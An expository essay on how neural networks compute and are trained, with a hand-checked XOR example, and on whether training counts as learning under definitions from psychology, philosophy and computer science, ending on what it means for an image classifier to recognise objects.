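# Neural networks as learned mappings from numbers to numbers: what "learning" and "understanding" mean for artificial systems

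## What does a neural network compute, and what does training change?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers and returns another by carrying out a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear operations. A training program sets the parameters by comparing the network's outputs with the outputs people want, changing every parameter slightly to shrink the difference, and repeating this many times. Networks built this way label photographs and transcribe speech, and large language models write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs.

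The word "neural" goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple logical element. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, keep the name only for historical reasons, since modern networks no longer draw on the biology. Other words borrowed from animals and people are more disputed. Engineers say that a network learns, recognises a face or understands a question, and critics answer that it only multiplies matrices, though both sides agree on nearly all of the mathematics.

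### Numbers in, numbers out

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel stores three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs in ten categories that researchers have long used for experiments. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

Text needs more preparation. A program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's index number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a short prompt becomes 29 index numbers, and 326 appears twice because the prompt contains the word "and" twice. The size of an index has no meaning, so the network replaces each index with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that training adjusts along with the other parameters.

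The numbers then pass through layers. A layer multiplies its input list x by a matrix W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a non-linear function g to each number that comes out:

h = g(Wx + b)

A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of W and b are parameters, which normally stay the same from one input to the next. The entries of h are activations, which the network computes afresh for every input and passes to the next layer.

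The last layer also outputs a list of numbers, and people decide what each place in the list stands for. A network that sorts pictures into six kinds produces six scores. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives six positive numbers that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax turns the fifth into 0.74 and the others into 0.10 or less. If the people who prepared the training examples used the fifth place for dogs, they read 0.74 as a 74 per cent probability that the picture shows a dog. They could have used the fifth place for ships and trained an equally good network. The programmer keeps the word "dog" in a separate list, which the network doesn't use in its calculations.

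### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. The following network has two hidden units, so called because they lie between input and output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = v1·h1 + v2·h2

All four entries of W are 1, and b is (0, −1). With v1 = 1 and v2 = −2, the network computes XOR. Jurafsky and Martin give the same construction with one more ReLU at the output, and credit it to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The table also lists the outputs for two other settings of v1 and v2, discussed below.

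| x1, x2 | XOR | h1 | h2 | y with v = (1, −2) | y with v = (1, −1) | y with v = (0.8, −1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the max operation, the network could not compute XOR, because y would have the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c for some constants a, b and c. For any function of that form, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). For XOR, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2, so no choice of constants works. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single linear layer.

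The linear version still fails if a cut-off is applied to its output. Suppose outputs above some value c* count as 1 and the rest as 0. The outputs at (1,0) and (0,1) must then add up to more than 2c*, and those at (0,0) and (1,1) to at most 2c*, but the two sums are equal. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation of single threshold units, the perceptrons of the time, in 1969. Geometrically, no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. The hidden layer solves this by moving the corners. It maps (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point, h = (1,0), and (1,1) to (2,1), so that a straight line can separate the cases.

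### What training changes

A network is usually written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output, and θ is the full set of parameters. The formula f stays fixed, and different values of θ give different functions. In the table's example, the network computes ordinary "or" when v = (1, −1) and exclusive-or when v = (1, −2).

Training is a search for a θ that makes the outputs fit a set of examples. For each example a loss measures the misfit; a common one is ½(y − t)², where t is the target, the output that people want. The quantity to bring down is the average loss L(θ) over all the examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, state the usual update rule in one line:

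θ_new = θ_old − η·∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The parameters usually start at random values. Simon and colleagues point out that anyone who runs this procedure can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, trained networks are hard to explain because so many interacting numbers change together.

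This example applies the rule to the small network for one step, with the first layer held fixed. The weights start at v1 = 1 and v2 = −1, and the input (1,1) has target 0. The activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss is 0.5. The slope of the loss is (y − t)·h1 = 2 with respect to v1 and (y − t)·h2 = 1 with respect to v2. At a learning rate of 0.1, v1 drops by 0.2 to 0.8 and v2 by 0.1 to −1.1. The output for (1,1) becomes 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.125.

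The same step made the output for (1,0) wrong. That output equals v1, which fell from the correct value of 1 to 0.8. More steps on (1,1) alone would bring the parameters to v = (0.6, −1.2), where the loss for (1,1) is zero but the network returns 0.6 for (1,0). This is why training averages the loss over examples. When the average covers all four rows of the table, (1,0) and (0,1) push v1 back up whenever it falls below 1, and only v = (1, −2) gives zero average loss. Gradient descent from the same start reaches this setting slowly. First v1 falls to about 0.74, then it rises again, and both parameters come within 0.005 of their final values after about 700 steps. With millions of examples, computing the full average before every step would take too much computation, so in practice programs average over a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and draw a new one for each step.

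In a real network training adjusts the earlier layers too, and for this it needs slopes for parameters that affect the output only through other numbers. Backpropagation supplies them. Gardos (2026), in the lecture *Neural Networks I*, describes it as the chain rule of calculus organised on a graph of the computation. Take the weight that multiplies x1 on its way into h1, currently 1. A change in this weight alters the sum inside the max, which alters h1, then y, then the loss, and the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links. At the starting values with input (1,1), that product is

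(y − t) · v1 · (slope of max) · x1 = 1 · 1 · 1 · 1 = 1

For the weight from x1 into h2, the product is 1 · (−1) · 1 · 1 = −1, so a downhill step lowers the first weight and raises the second. The two products share the factor (y − t). The algorithm computes such shared factors once, at the output, and passes them backwards layer by layer, which makes the method practical for networks with billions of parameters. Some links have a slope of zero. With input (0,0), the sum inside h2 is −1, where the max is flat, so the example doesn't change the weights into h2. Long chains of slopes close to zero made early deep networks hard to train, and Jurafsky and Martin consider it an advantage of ReLU that its slope stays at 1 for every positive sum, however large.

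Backpropagation only computes slopes. Gradient descent is the separate rule that uses them to change the parameters.

### What the universal approximation theorem promises

Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that, with enough hidden units, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs. Its output can stay within any chosen margin of error greater than zero everywhere in the region. Cybenko's units used an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and later versions of the theorem cover other non-linear functions as long as they are not polynomials.

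Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains how sigmoids can be combined to trace any curve. With large weights, each sigmoid becomes almost a step, the difference of two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights will follow the curve. The XOR network contains a piece of this construction. Let s = x1 + x2. With v = (1, −1), the output is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, then stays level. With v = (1, −2), it rises to a peak at s = 1, then keeps falling. Adding a third unit, max(0, s − 2), with weight 1 stops the fall at zero and leaves a bump between s = 0 and s = 2.

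A large network can approximate almost any sensible input-output relationship, which is roughly how *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) puts it. But the theorem only establishes that suitable parameters exist. Halverson notes that it doesn't establish how many units a given accuracy requires or whether gradient descent will find the right parameters. It also guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, adds that real training has only finite data, but grants that the capacity to represent a function is not the bottleneck. That seems a fair reading. Textbooks are sometimes less precise, as when Jurafsky and Martin write that a network with one hidden layer can be shown to "learn any function", although Cybenko's proof concerns representing functions, not learning them.

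A network may be able to represent a function that training struggles to find. Parity functions are an example. A parity function returns 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some chosen subset are 1; with two inputs, both in the subset, it is XOR. A modest network can represent any particular parity function, but training has difficulty discovering from examples which subset was chosen. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that at any given parameter setting the gradient is, with high probability, almost the same whichever subset produced the labels, so a gradient step carries almost no information about the target. Widening or deepening the network does not help. This result is a strong practical warning, but it does not prove that gradient training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm could still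 reconstruct the parity function from such gradients.

### Memorising and generalising

Networks with a low loss on the training examples can behave very differently on other inputs, so engineers hold some examples back and test the trained network on them. A network that gives correct outputs on the held-back examples generalises, while one that fits the training examples but does no better than chance on the held-back ones has only memorised its training data.

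The XOR network shows how the answer for an unseen case can depend on the network's structure and its starting parameters. Training v1 and v2 from the same start as before, but without (0,1), still brings them to (1, −2). The network then gives the right answer for (0,1) because its first layer adds the two inputs and so treats (0,1) exactly like (1,0). If (1,1) is left out instead, h2 is zero on the other three examples, so the slope for v2 is zero and v2 stays at −1. The loss is already zero, but the network returns 1 for (1,1), which is the answer for "or". The three training examples fit "or" and "exclusive-or" equally well, so the starting value of v2 determines the answer for (1,1).

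In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, then trained the same network with the same settings on a copy of the dataset with every label replaced by a random one. Both versions reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, and fitting the random labels took only a little longer. On unseen images, the first scored 85.75 per cent and the second 9.78 per cent, about what guessing yields with ten categories. One therefore cannot tell from the number of parameters and the training loss whether a network has learned something that carries over to new images. Theories at the time tied good generalisation to limited capacity, so they could not explain why the first network did so well. Simon and colleagues still describe networks as generalising better than classical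 theory can explain.

In a recent version of the experiment, Attri and Guth (2026), *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starts in each condition. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed about unseen images. When the networks were all trained on the same set of random labels, they agreed on the training images, but on unseen images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Even so, memorising in a network is unlike filling in separate rows of a table. With more training examples, each one had to be shown fewer times before the network fitted nearly all of them, although the random labels had no pattern to share. This also happened when the images were random pixels, but only when the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed. Attri and Guth cannot yet explain this effect, and they tested only small networks on a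 single image collection.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", in which a network memorises its training data, trains for a long time with no visible progress on other data, and then quite suddenly begins to generalise.

### Large language models

A large language model is a network of the same general kind, with anywhere from under a billion to trillions of parameters. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer, in which ordinary layers alternate with "attention" layers, which mix the activations at each position with those at earlier positions in proportions that the network computes from the text. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. To generate text,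 a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the target is the token that actually came next in a large body of text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to it, or about 0.82 if that token was "all". A model at this stage continues text but often ignores requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early model responded with another request of the same sort. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where updates make the token sequences that led to correct answers more probable. After this last stage, models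 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Halverson notes that because each new token requires another pass through the network, a longer chain allows computations that no single pass could complete. All four stages change the parameters, but a user's prompt normally does not. Examples in a prompt can improve the model's answers, which engineers call in-context learning, but they affect only the activations, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

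## Is training a kind of learning?

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a 2015 paper that lists more than fifty definitions of learning from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Training a neural network counts as learning under many definitions but not others. The definitions differ on what must change in the learner and what must cause the change, and some also require the learner to end up knowing something.

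### Learning as better performance

In *Why Should Machines Learn?*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1983) defined learning very broadly, as any change in a system that makes it do better the next time on the same task or another of the same kind. A gradient step that lowers a network's error counts as learning under this definition.

Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected that Herbert Simon's definition is both too broad and too narrow. People who put a new blade in a razor shave better the next morning, but they have learned nothing. Readers who find out that Scott was born on a Tuesday have learned something, though it is hard to think of a task this would help them with. Scott also discusses a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s. Practice against weak opponents made it better at beating weak opponents and worse at beating strong ones, so under Simon's definition the same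 change counts as learning for one task but not for the other. Scott preferred to define learning as any process in which a system builds a representation of its past dealings with its environment that the system itself can retrieve and interpret. This definition excludes the new razor blade and includes the fact about Tuesday, but whether it covers neural networks depends on what "interpret" means.

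Tom Mitchell avoided the checkers problem in a 1997 textbook by making the task part of the definition of learning. In his definition, quoted in Kodelja's *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* (2019), a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a checkers program, E could be games against itself, T playing checkers, and P the share of games won. "The program learned" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies E, T and P, and Samuel's program can learn to beat weak players without learning to beat strong ones.

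Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, object that a program's performance does not always show what it has learned. Suppose one program gives rain a 20 per cent chance and puts the loss from a soaking at 10, while another gives rain a 40 per cent chance and puts the loss at 5. For both, the expected loss from going out without an umbrella is 2, so they make the same choice, although at most one of them has the right probability. Kim and Kang prove that such pairs exist for standard problems of choice under uncertainty. They add that the difficulty can disappear when the program's task is to estimate the probabilities themselves. Language models have that task in pretraining, so the objection is weak there.

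### Probably approximately correct learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant wanted a mathematical account of what a machine can learn in a reasonable amount of time. He started from the informal idea that a program has learned a skill if it acquired the skill by any means other than explicit programming. By this standard, an image classifier has learned, because nobody wrote its weights. Many sources credit Samuel with nearly the same definition, but Kodelja notes that the 1959 article they cite doesn't contain it.

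Valiant's formal definition is stricter, and it applies to a whole class of rules, such as all logical rules of a certain form. Nature draws examples at random from some distribution D, and the learner has to work out which rule f in the class they illustrate. In the notation of later textbooks, the class is learnable if one algorithm, for every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, returns a rule g such that

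Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here error(g) is the probability that g and f disagree about a fresh example from D. The rule g is "approximately correct" because its error is at most ε, and "probably" so because the chance of drawing a sample that leads to a larger error is at most δ. The running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The 1984 version uses a single number h, with 1/h in place of both ε and δ. It also requires that g never accept a case that doesn't fit f, though g may miss some that do.

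Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds an enormous number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, this is about 2,921 draws. As long as the types not yet drawn make up at least 1 per cent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a new one, and fewer than ten such successes in 2,921 draws would be very unlikely.

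The learner in this example only keeps a list of what it has seen, which is enough because there are only ten types. The 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can each take 256 values, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. A list of the 50,000 training images would therefore be useless for almost any new photograph, and a learner must generalise to do well. Valiant points out that if secure ciphers exist, then some functions are easy to compute but impossible for any efficient learner to learn in this sense, since anyone who could learn a cipher from examples could break it.

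Kim and Kang consider this definition circular. The guarantee holds only if new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, and they argue that a machine would first have to learn that distribution. But the guarantee holds if the condition is true, whether or not the learner knows it, just as a child can learn the way to school without first making sure that the streets will stay where they are.

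### Learning as a changed response to the environment

Psychologists who study animals usually can't see what changes inside the learner. So in 2013 Jan De Houwer and two colleagues proposed defining learning only by its cause and effect, as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a repeated sound, a sound that comes with food, or a lever press that brings food. Under this definition, an animal that jumps at a single loud bang has not learned, because one bang is not a regularity.

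The word "organism" excludes machines, and *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?* (Burgos, 2018) finds the same restriction in most behavioural definitions. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) drops it. There, any system learns if its behaviour towards a stimulus changes because of regularities in its environment, and learning is distinguished from programming or damaging the system. An engineer who types new weights into a network has programmed it. In training, a program also writes the weights, but which weights it writes depends on how images are paired with labels, so training counts as learning under this definition.

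A system can also learn without showing it. In a well-known 1930 experiment, rats wandered through a maze that contained no food and seemed to learn little, but when the experimenters added food, the rats quickly found the way. Because of such cases, Lövdén and colleagues define learning by changes inside the learner as well as by behaviour. They say a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information. For example, someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on reading it a second time. Lövdén and colleagues explicitly meant the definition to cover machines, and they avoided the word "experience" because few people would accept that computers have any.

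### Definitions that require knowledge

Philosophers of education mostly describe human learning as acquiring knowledge, and many take knowledge to be true belief for which the believer has good reasons. Kodelja quotes the philosopher David Hamlyn, who concluded that conditioning is not learning if learning has to produce knowledge. On this view, a dog conditioned to salivate at the sound of a bell has not learned, because it has gained a habit rather than knowledge.

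The most demanding definition that Kodelja discusses comes from the logician Selmer Bringsjord and three co-authors, who argued in 2018 that machine learning is not "real learning". They take the thing to be learned to be a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers, on the ground that anything a computer computes can take this form. An agent has really learned f only if it

- understands the formal definition of f,
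- can produce f(x) for every natural number x, and
- can prove that these answers are correct.

A ReLU network of the kind described above fails the second condition even for the function n². Its graph is a finite number of straight pieces joined together, so beyond the last bend it follows a straight line, while n² keeps curving upwards. More training can move the last bend further out but can't remove the problem, and gradient descent doesn't produce a proof either.

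These conditions describe what a good mathematics student can do at the end of a course, but they exclude much else that people call learning. A ten-year-old who multiplies correctly can rarely prove that the method works, and Kodelja reports that Bringsjord and his co-authors found no real learning in conditioning, learning by observation or several other processes that psychologists study as learning. The proof condition also separates people from machines less clearly than it did in 2018, because language models now write proofs that computers can check. The first condition, understanding, is still in dispute.

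Kim and Kang's definition falls between these extremes. They say a machine learns a function when it computes it successfully, meaning it is right most of the time and is also assured of being right. A broken clock shows the correct time twice a day, and a machine that reads it at one of those moments gets the time right without learning it. They think machines can learn how often a given sentence occurs in a finite body of text, because the occurrences can be counted. They also think no machine can learn the probabilities of r-star, an interest rate that economists infer from models, because nobody can observe it.

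Some critics call "machine learning" a misnomer, drawing on the learning sciences, which study how people learn in classrooms and workplaces. Several theories in that field, as Lövdén and colleagues summarise them, describe learning as a change in how someone takes part in a social practice. An apprentice learns a trade by gradually taking on more of the shop's work, whereas an image classifier has no such role to grow into. This is a sensible way to study apprentices, but as a general definition of learning it would also exclude a rat that learns a maze alone.

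Kodelja replies that "real learning" can mean either learning as opposed to something that merely looks like it, or the highest form of human learning. Machine learning in 2019 was real in the first sense but not the second, so each side was right in the sense it meant. One of Kodelja's arguments is that Samuel's program could simply store positions and their scores, and if that was as real as human rote learning, more advanced programs must have learned too. That premise is doubtful, since Hamlyn held that even a person learning by rote has to understand what is going on. A broader and stronger reply is that anyone may choose a definition, but those who choose one that excludes conditioning should explain why they depart from how scientists who study learning normally use the word.

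### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. The answer list is a program that stores questions with their correct answers and looks up the answer when a question is repeated. The fitted line predicts one quantity from another, such as weight from height, using a slope and starting point that a program chose to minimise the squared error. The dog salivates at a bell that used to come before food. The last two columns apply the definitions to what training did to an image classifier and a large language model.

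| Definition | Answer list | Fitted line | Conditioned dog | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon: does better next time | yes | yes | only if salivating early is "better" | yes | yes |
| Mitchell: improves at T, by P, through E | yes, for repeated questions | yes | the wording covers only programs | yes | yes |
| Valiant: small error on fresh cases, guaranteed | only if possible cases are few | yes, if the true relation is a line | no known guarantee | good test results, no guarantee | good test results, no guarantee |
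| De Houwer and Hughes: regularities change responses | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lövdén and colleagues: information changes potential behaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gains justified true belief | no | no | no | no | disputed |
| Changes its part in a social practice | no | no | no | no | disputed |
| Bringsjord and co-authors: understands, computes, proves | no | no | no | no | can prove some answers; understanding disputed |

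No definition in the table clearly includes the dog and excludes the classifier. The 2013 wording of the functional definition would, but only because of the word "organism". To claim that animals learn but trained networks don't, one therefore has to point to a further difference, such as consciousness or a biological need that the learning serves, and explain why learning depends on it.

Two of the differences between the definitions are differences of kind. The first is whether a system changes because of a pattern in what it encounters or because somebody installs the change. An answer list that a programmer typed in would fail several rows that the self-made list passes. The second is the difference between being right and having a justification, which greater accuracy does not provide. Most other contrasts between the five cases are matters of degree, such as how many examples the system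 needs, how long the change lasts, and how far it carries over to new cases. The line has two adjustable numbers and a language model may have trillions, but in both a program sets the numbers by reducing an error. The permissive sense of "learn" is therefore weak. Someone can accept that a network has learned, in the sense that a fitted line has, without accepting that it understands anything.

### Memorised labels

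The random-label experiment of 2016 suggests that a single network can look up memorised answers and generalise to new cases at the same time, so the two may not differ in kind. Zhang and colleagues found that the same image classifier could fit true labels and random ones perfectly, but generalised only from the true ones. They also trained networks on data in which each label had been replaced with a random one with probability p. The networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with p, until it reached the 90 per cent expected from guessing. At intermediate values of p, then, a network learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the exceptions.

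The researchers also tried rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranging each image differently, and replacing the images with random noise. The networks fitted all three sets. They fitted noise faster than photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, although the researchers had not tuned its settings for the task.

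Engineers try to discourage memorising with techniques such as cropping the training images at random or penalising large weights. Using both raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on new images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them. Even with such techniques, the large ImageNet network could fit about 90 per cent of random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can give any outputs whatever to n different inputs of d numbers each. The network has the form

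c(x) = w₁·max(0, a·x − b₁) + … + wₙ·max(0, a·x − bₙ)

The list a contains d numbers, chosen so that a·x is different for every training image, which puts the images in order along a line. The value b₁ lies below the first image, b₂ lies between the first and the second, and so on. The first image then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and each further image activates one more. One can choose w₁ to get the first output right, then w₂ to get the second right without changing the first, and so on. The resulting network is in effect a list of the training answers. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, it needs 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

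Zhang and colleagues write that learning is impossible with random labels, meaning that there is no relation between images and labels to find. In another sense, the network did learn the labels, much as a person can learn a page of a telephone directory. Mitchell's definition distinguishes these senses by specifying the experience, the task and the performance measure. The network improved at repeating the labels of the 50,000 training images but did not improve at labelling other images.

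*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that networks that could in effect represent only simple rules could not have fitted the random labels, so such a limit can't explain why the network trained on true labels generalised so well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the same behaviour in simple linear models and explains it by "soft" biases, which favour some solutions over others without excluding any. Gradient descent can supply such a bias. Take a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights starting at zero, and the single training example (1,1) with target 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (2,0) and (5,−3). Because the two inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends with both weights at 1, the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that this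 preference for small weights holds for linear models in general, but they found that it doesn't fully explain which networks generalise.

### How much of the learning do engineers do?

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that learning in AI systems is "outsourced" to human experts. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose the loss, fix the order of the training stages and judge the result. After they release the model, it learns "essentially nothing". A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, may try things at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and the toddler decides when to switch between these.

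This causes practical problems. In use, a model encounters situations that its training data did not contain, and the world keeps changing, so the assumption behind Valiant's guarantee fails. An animal adjusts to such changes, but people have to gather new data and retrain a model. Dupoux and colleagues list three abilities that animals have and current AI systems lack: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. The researchers propose a controller that would use signals such as surprise and uncertainty to direct learning, but it is only a blueprint, and they expect that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

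The title of Dupoux and colleagues' paper goes further than its argument. The paper divides learning into learning from observation and learning from action, and includes both infants and networks in each group. At six months, babies can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. The paper treats this as the same broad kind of learning as training a network to predict missing or future parts of its data. It concludes that AI systems don't learn *autonomously*, which is compatible with saying that they learn during training.

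It also seems wrong to say that the engineers do the learning. They choose the photographs and the loss, but they couldn't have written down the weights beforehand, and after training they still don't know which ones distinguish cats from dogs. Scott made a similar point in 1983 about chess grandmasters, who cannot supply a procedure that reproduces their own play. Scott also borrowed the psychologist Donald Hebb's distinction between the ability to acquire intelligent performance and the performance itself, and observed that in the programs of the time the ability belonged to the designer and only the performance to the program. Modern training divides that ability between the engineers, who arrange the conditions as a teacher picks the textbook and sets the examination, and the training procedure, which finds the parameters. The criticism still holds in one respect, though, because a pupil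 can also look for a better textbook and the training procedure cannot.

### Learning during use

Dupoux and colleagues leave adaptation after release to the users, who can write prompts or pay for more training. Prompts can do more than this suggests. A calculation with no adjustable parts can still respond to examples. Consider the fixed formula

prediction = x · (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²)

which takes two examples and a new input x. Given the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the input 4, it returns 12. Given (1, −2) and (2, −4) and the same input, it returns −8. Each time it has fitted a line through the origin to the examples, and nothing in the formula has changed.

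Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras and two colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer can acquire this sort of ability through training. They trained it on sequences of examples, each pairing a list of 20 random numbers with the output of a linear function, and chose a new random function for every sequence. They then fixed the parameters and gave the network examples of new linear functions. Its predictions for new inputs were about as good as those of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. They got similar results with transformers trained on more complicated functions, including decision trees and small neural networks.

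De Houwer and Hughes's definition covers this case, because a regularity in the prompt changes the response to the next input. Definitions that require a lasting change exclude it, unless a program saves the examples and supplies them again later. The prompt only selects a function from a family that training prepared the network for, which one could count against calling this learning, but Valiant's learners also work within a given class of rules, and human learners start with expectations of their own. The complaint that users do the work applies to examples that a user has written, but less to a language model that runs code, reads the error message and tries something else, because the model's own actions produced those examples.

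Other systems change their parameters in use. In test-time training, a program takes further gradient steps on material the model receives after release, and a separate checker sometimes selects which attempts to train on. Dupoux and colleagues list examples from 2025 and 2026 in language models, models that combine images and text, speech recognition and robots. They call these methods exciting but minor variations on a rigid system, compared with children, who learn an entire language at what an engineer would call test time. That is a reasonable judgement of scale, but the methods show that engineers choose to fix a model's parameters after release and can already relax that restriction.

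They have good reasons for making it. In the small network described earlier, a step that improved the output for (1,1) spoiled the output for (1,0), and a large network that trains only on today's material can lose earlier abilities in the same way. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

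Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the balance between the old task and the new one. Parameters that mattered for the old task become hard to change, while the others stay free. Dupoux and colleagues compare the method to critical periods in animals, after which parts of the brain change less easily. They also warn that systems that continue learning would be harder to keep to their intended goals.

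### Training compared with evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that it may be a mistake to compare training with an individual animal's learning. A network usually starts from random parameters, whereas evolution has already shaped an animal's nervous system by birth, which is why a foal can walk within hours. Training has to provide both what an animal inherits and what it learns, which would help to explain why a language model needs so much more text than a child hears. On this view, a pretrained network corresponds roughly to a newborn with a good deal built in, and the closest equivalent to an animal's own learning happens later, in the prompt or in further training.

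Comparing training to evolution is useful for judging how much data a network needs, but the two processes work differently. Natural selection acts on whole organisms through how many offspring they leave, and it has no list of correct outputs. Gradient descent uses each batch of examples to compute how every parameter should change. Evolution also has to pass its results through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. That is far too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain with perhaps 100 trillion of them. Genes can therefore only specify rules for growing a brain, whereas training sets each connection of a network directly.

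Dupoux and colleagues draw the parallel differently. They describe two nested loops: in the outer loop, evolution adjusts a creature's starting state, and in the inner loop, the creature learns from its surroundings during its life. For artificial systems, they place today's training algorithms in the inner loop and the research community in the outer loop, where it tries out designs, publishes the results and builds on the designs that work.

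Training could still be a kind of learning even if it resembles evolution more closely. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer said that one could regard evolution as a form of learning in which the species adapts. If a definition covers only changes within one lifetime, whether training counts depends on when a network's life begins. Biology offers little help with that, because animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Foals inherit their parents' genes but have to learn the local paths. A copy of a trained network receives everything the original acquired, a difference from human experts that Herbert Simon stressed in 1983.

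## Does an image classifier recognise objects?

By most of these definitions an image classifier has learned something. Whether it has learned to recognise dogs is harder to say, because people use "recognises a dog" for at least four abilities:

- discriminating, or giving different outputs for dogs and for other things
- labelling, or giving the label "dog" to dogs and other labels to other things
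- tracking, or keeping to the right label when the dog turns round, walks into shade or lies on a sofa instead of a lawn
- taking something to be a dog

Even a very simple program can discriminate between kinds of object. One that adds up the green in a photograph will separate dogs from ships if the dogs are standing on grass. It will label them correctly once a programmer attaches the word "dog" to high totals, but it will fail to track a dog that goes indoors. Taking something to be a dog involves more than reliably picking out dogs. Someone who takes a distant animal to be a dog expects it to bark, may be wrong, and can then reconsider.

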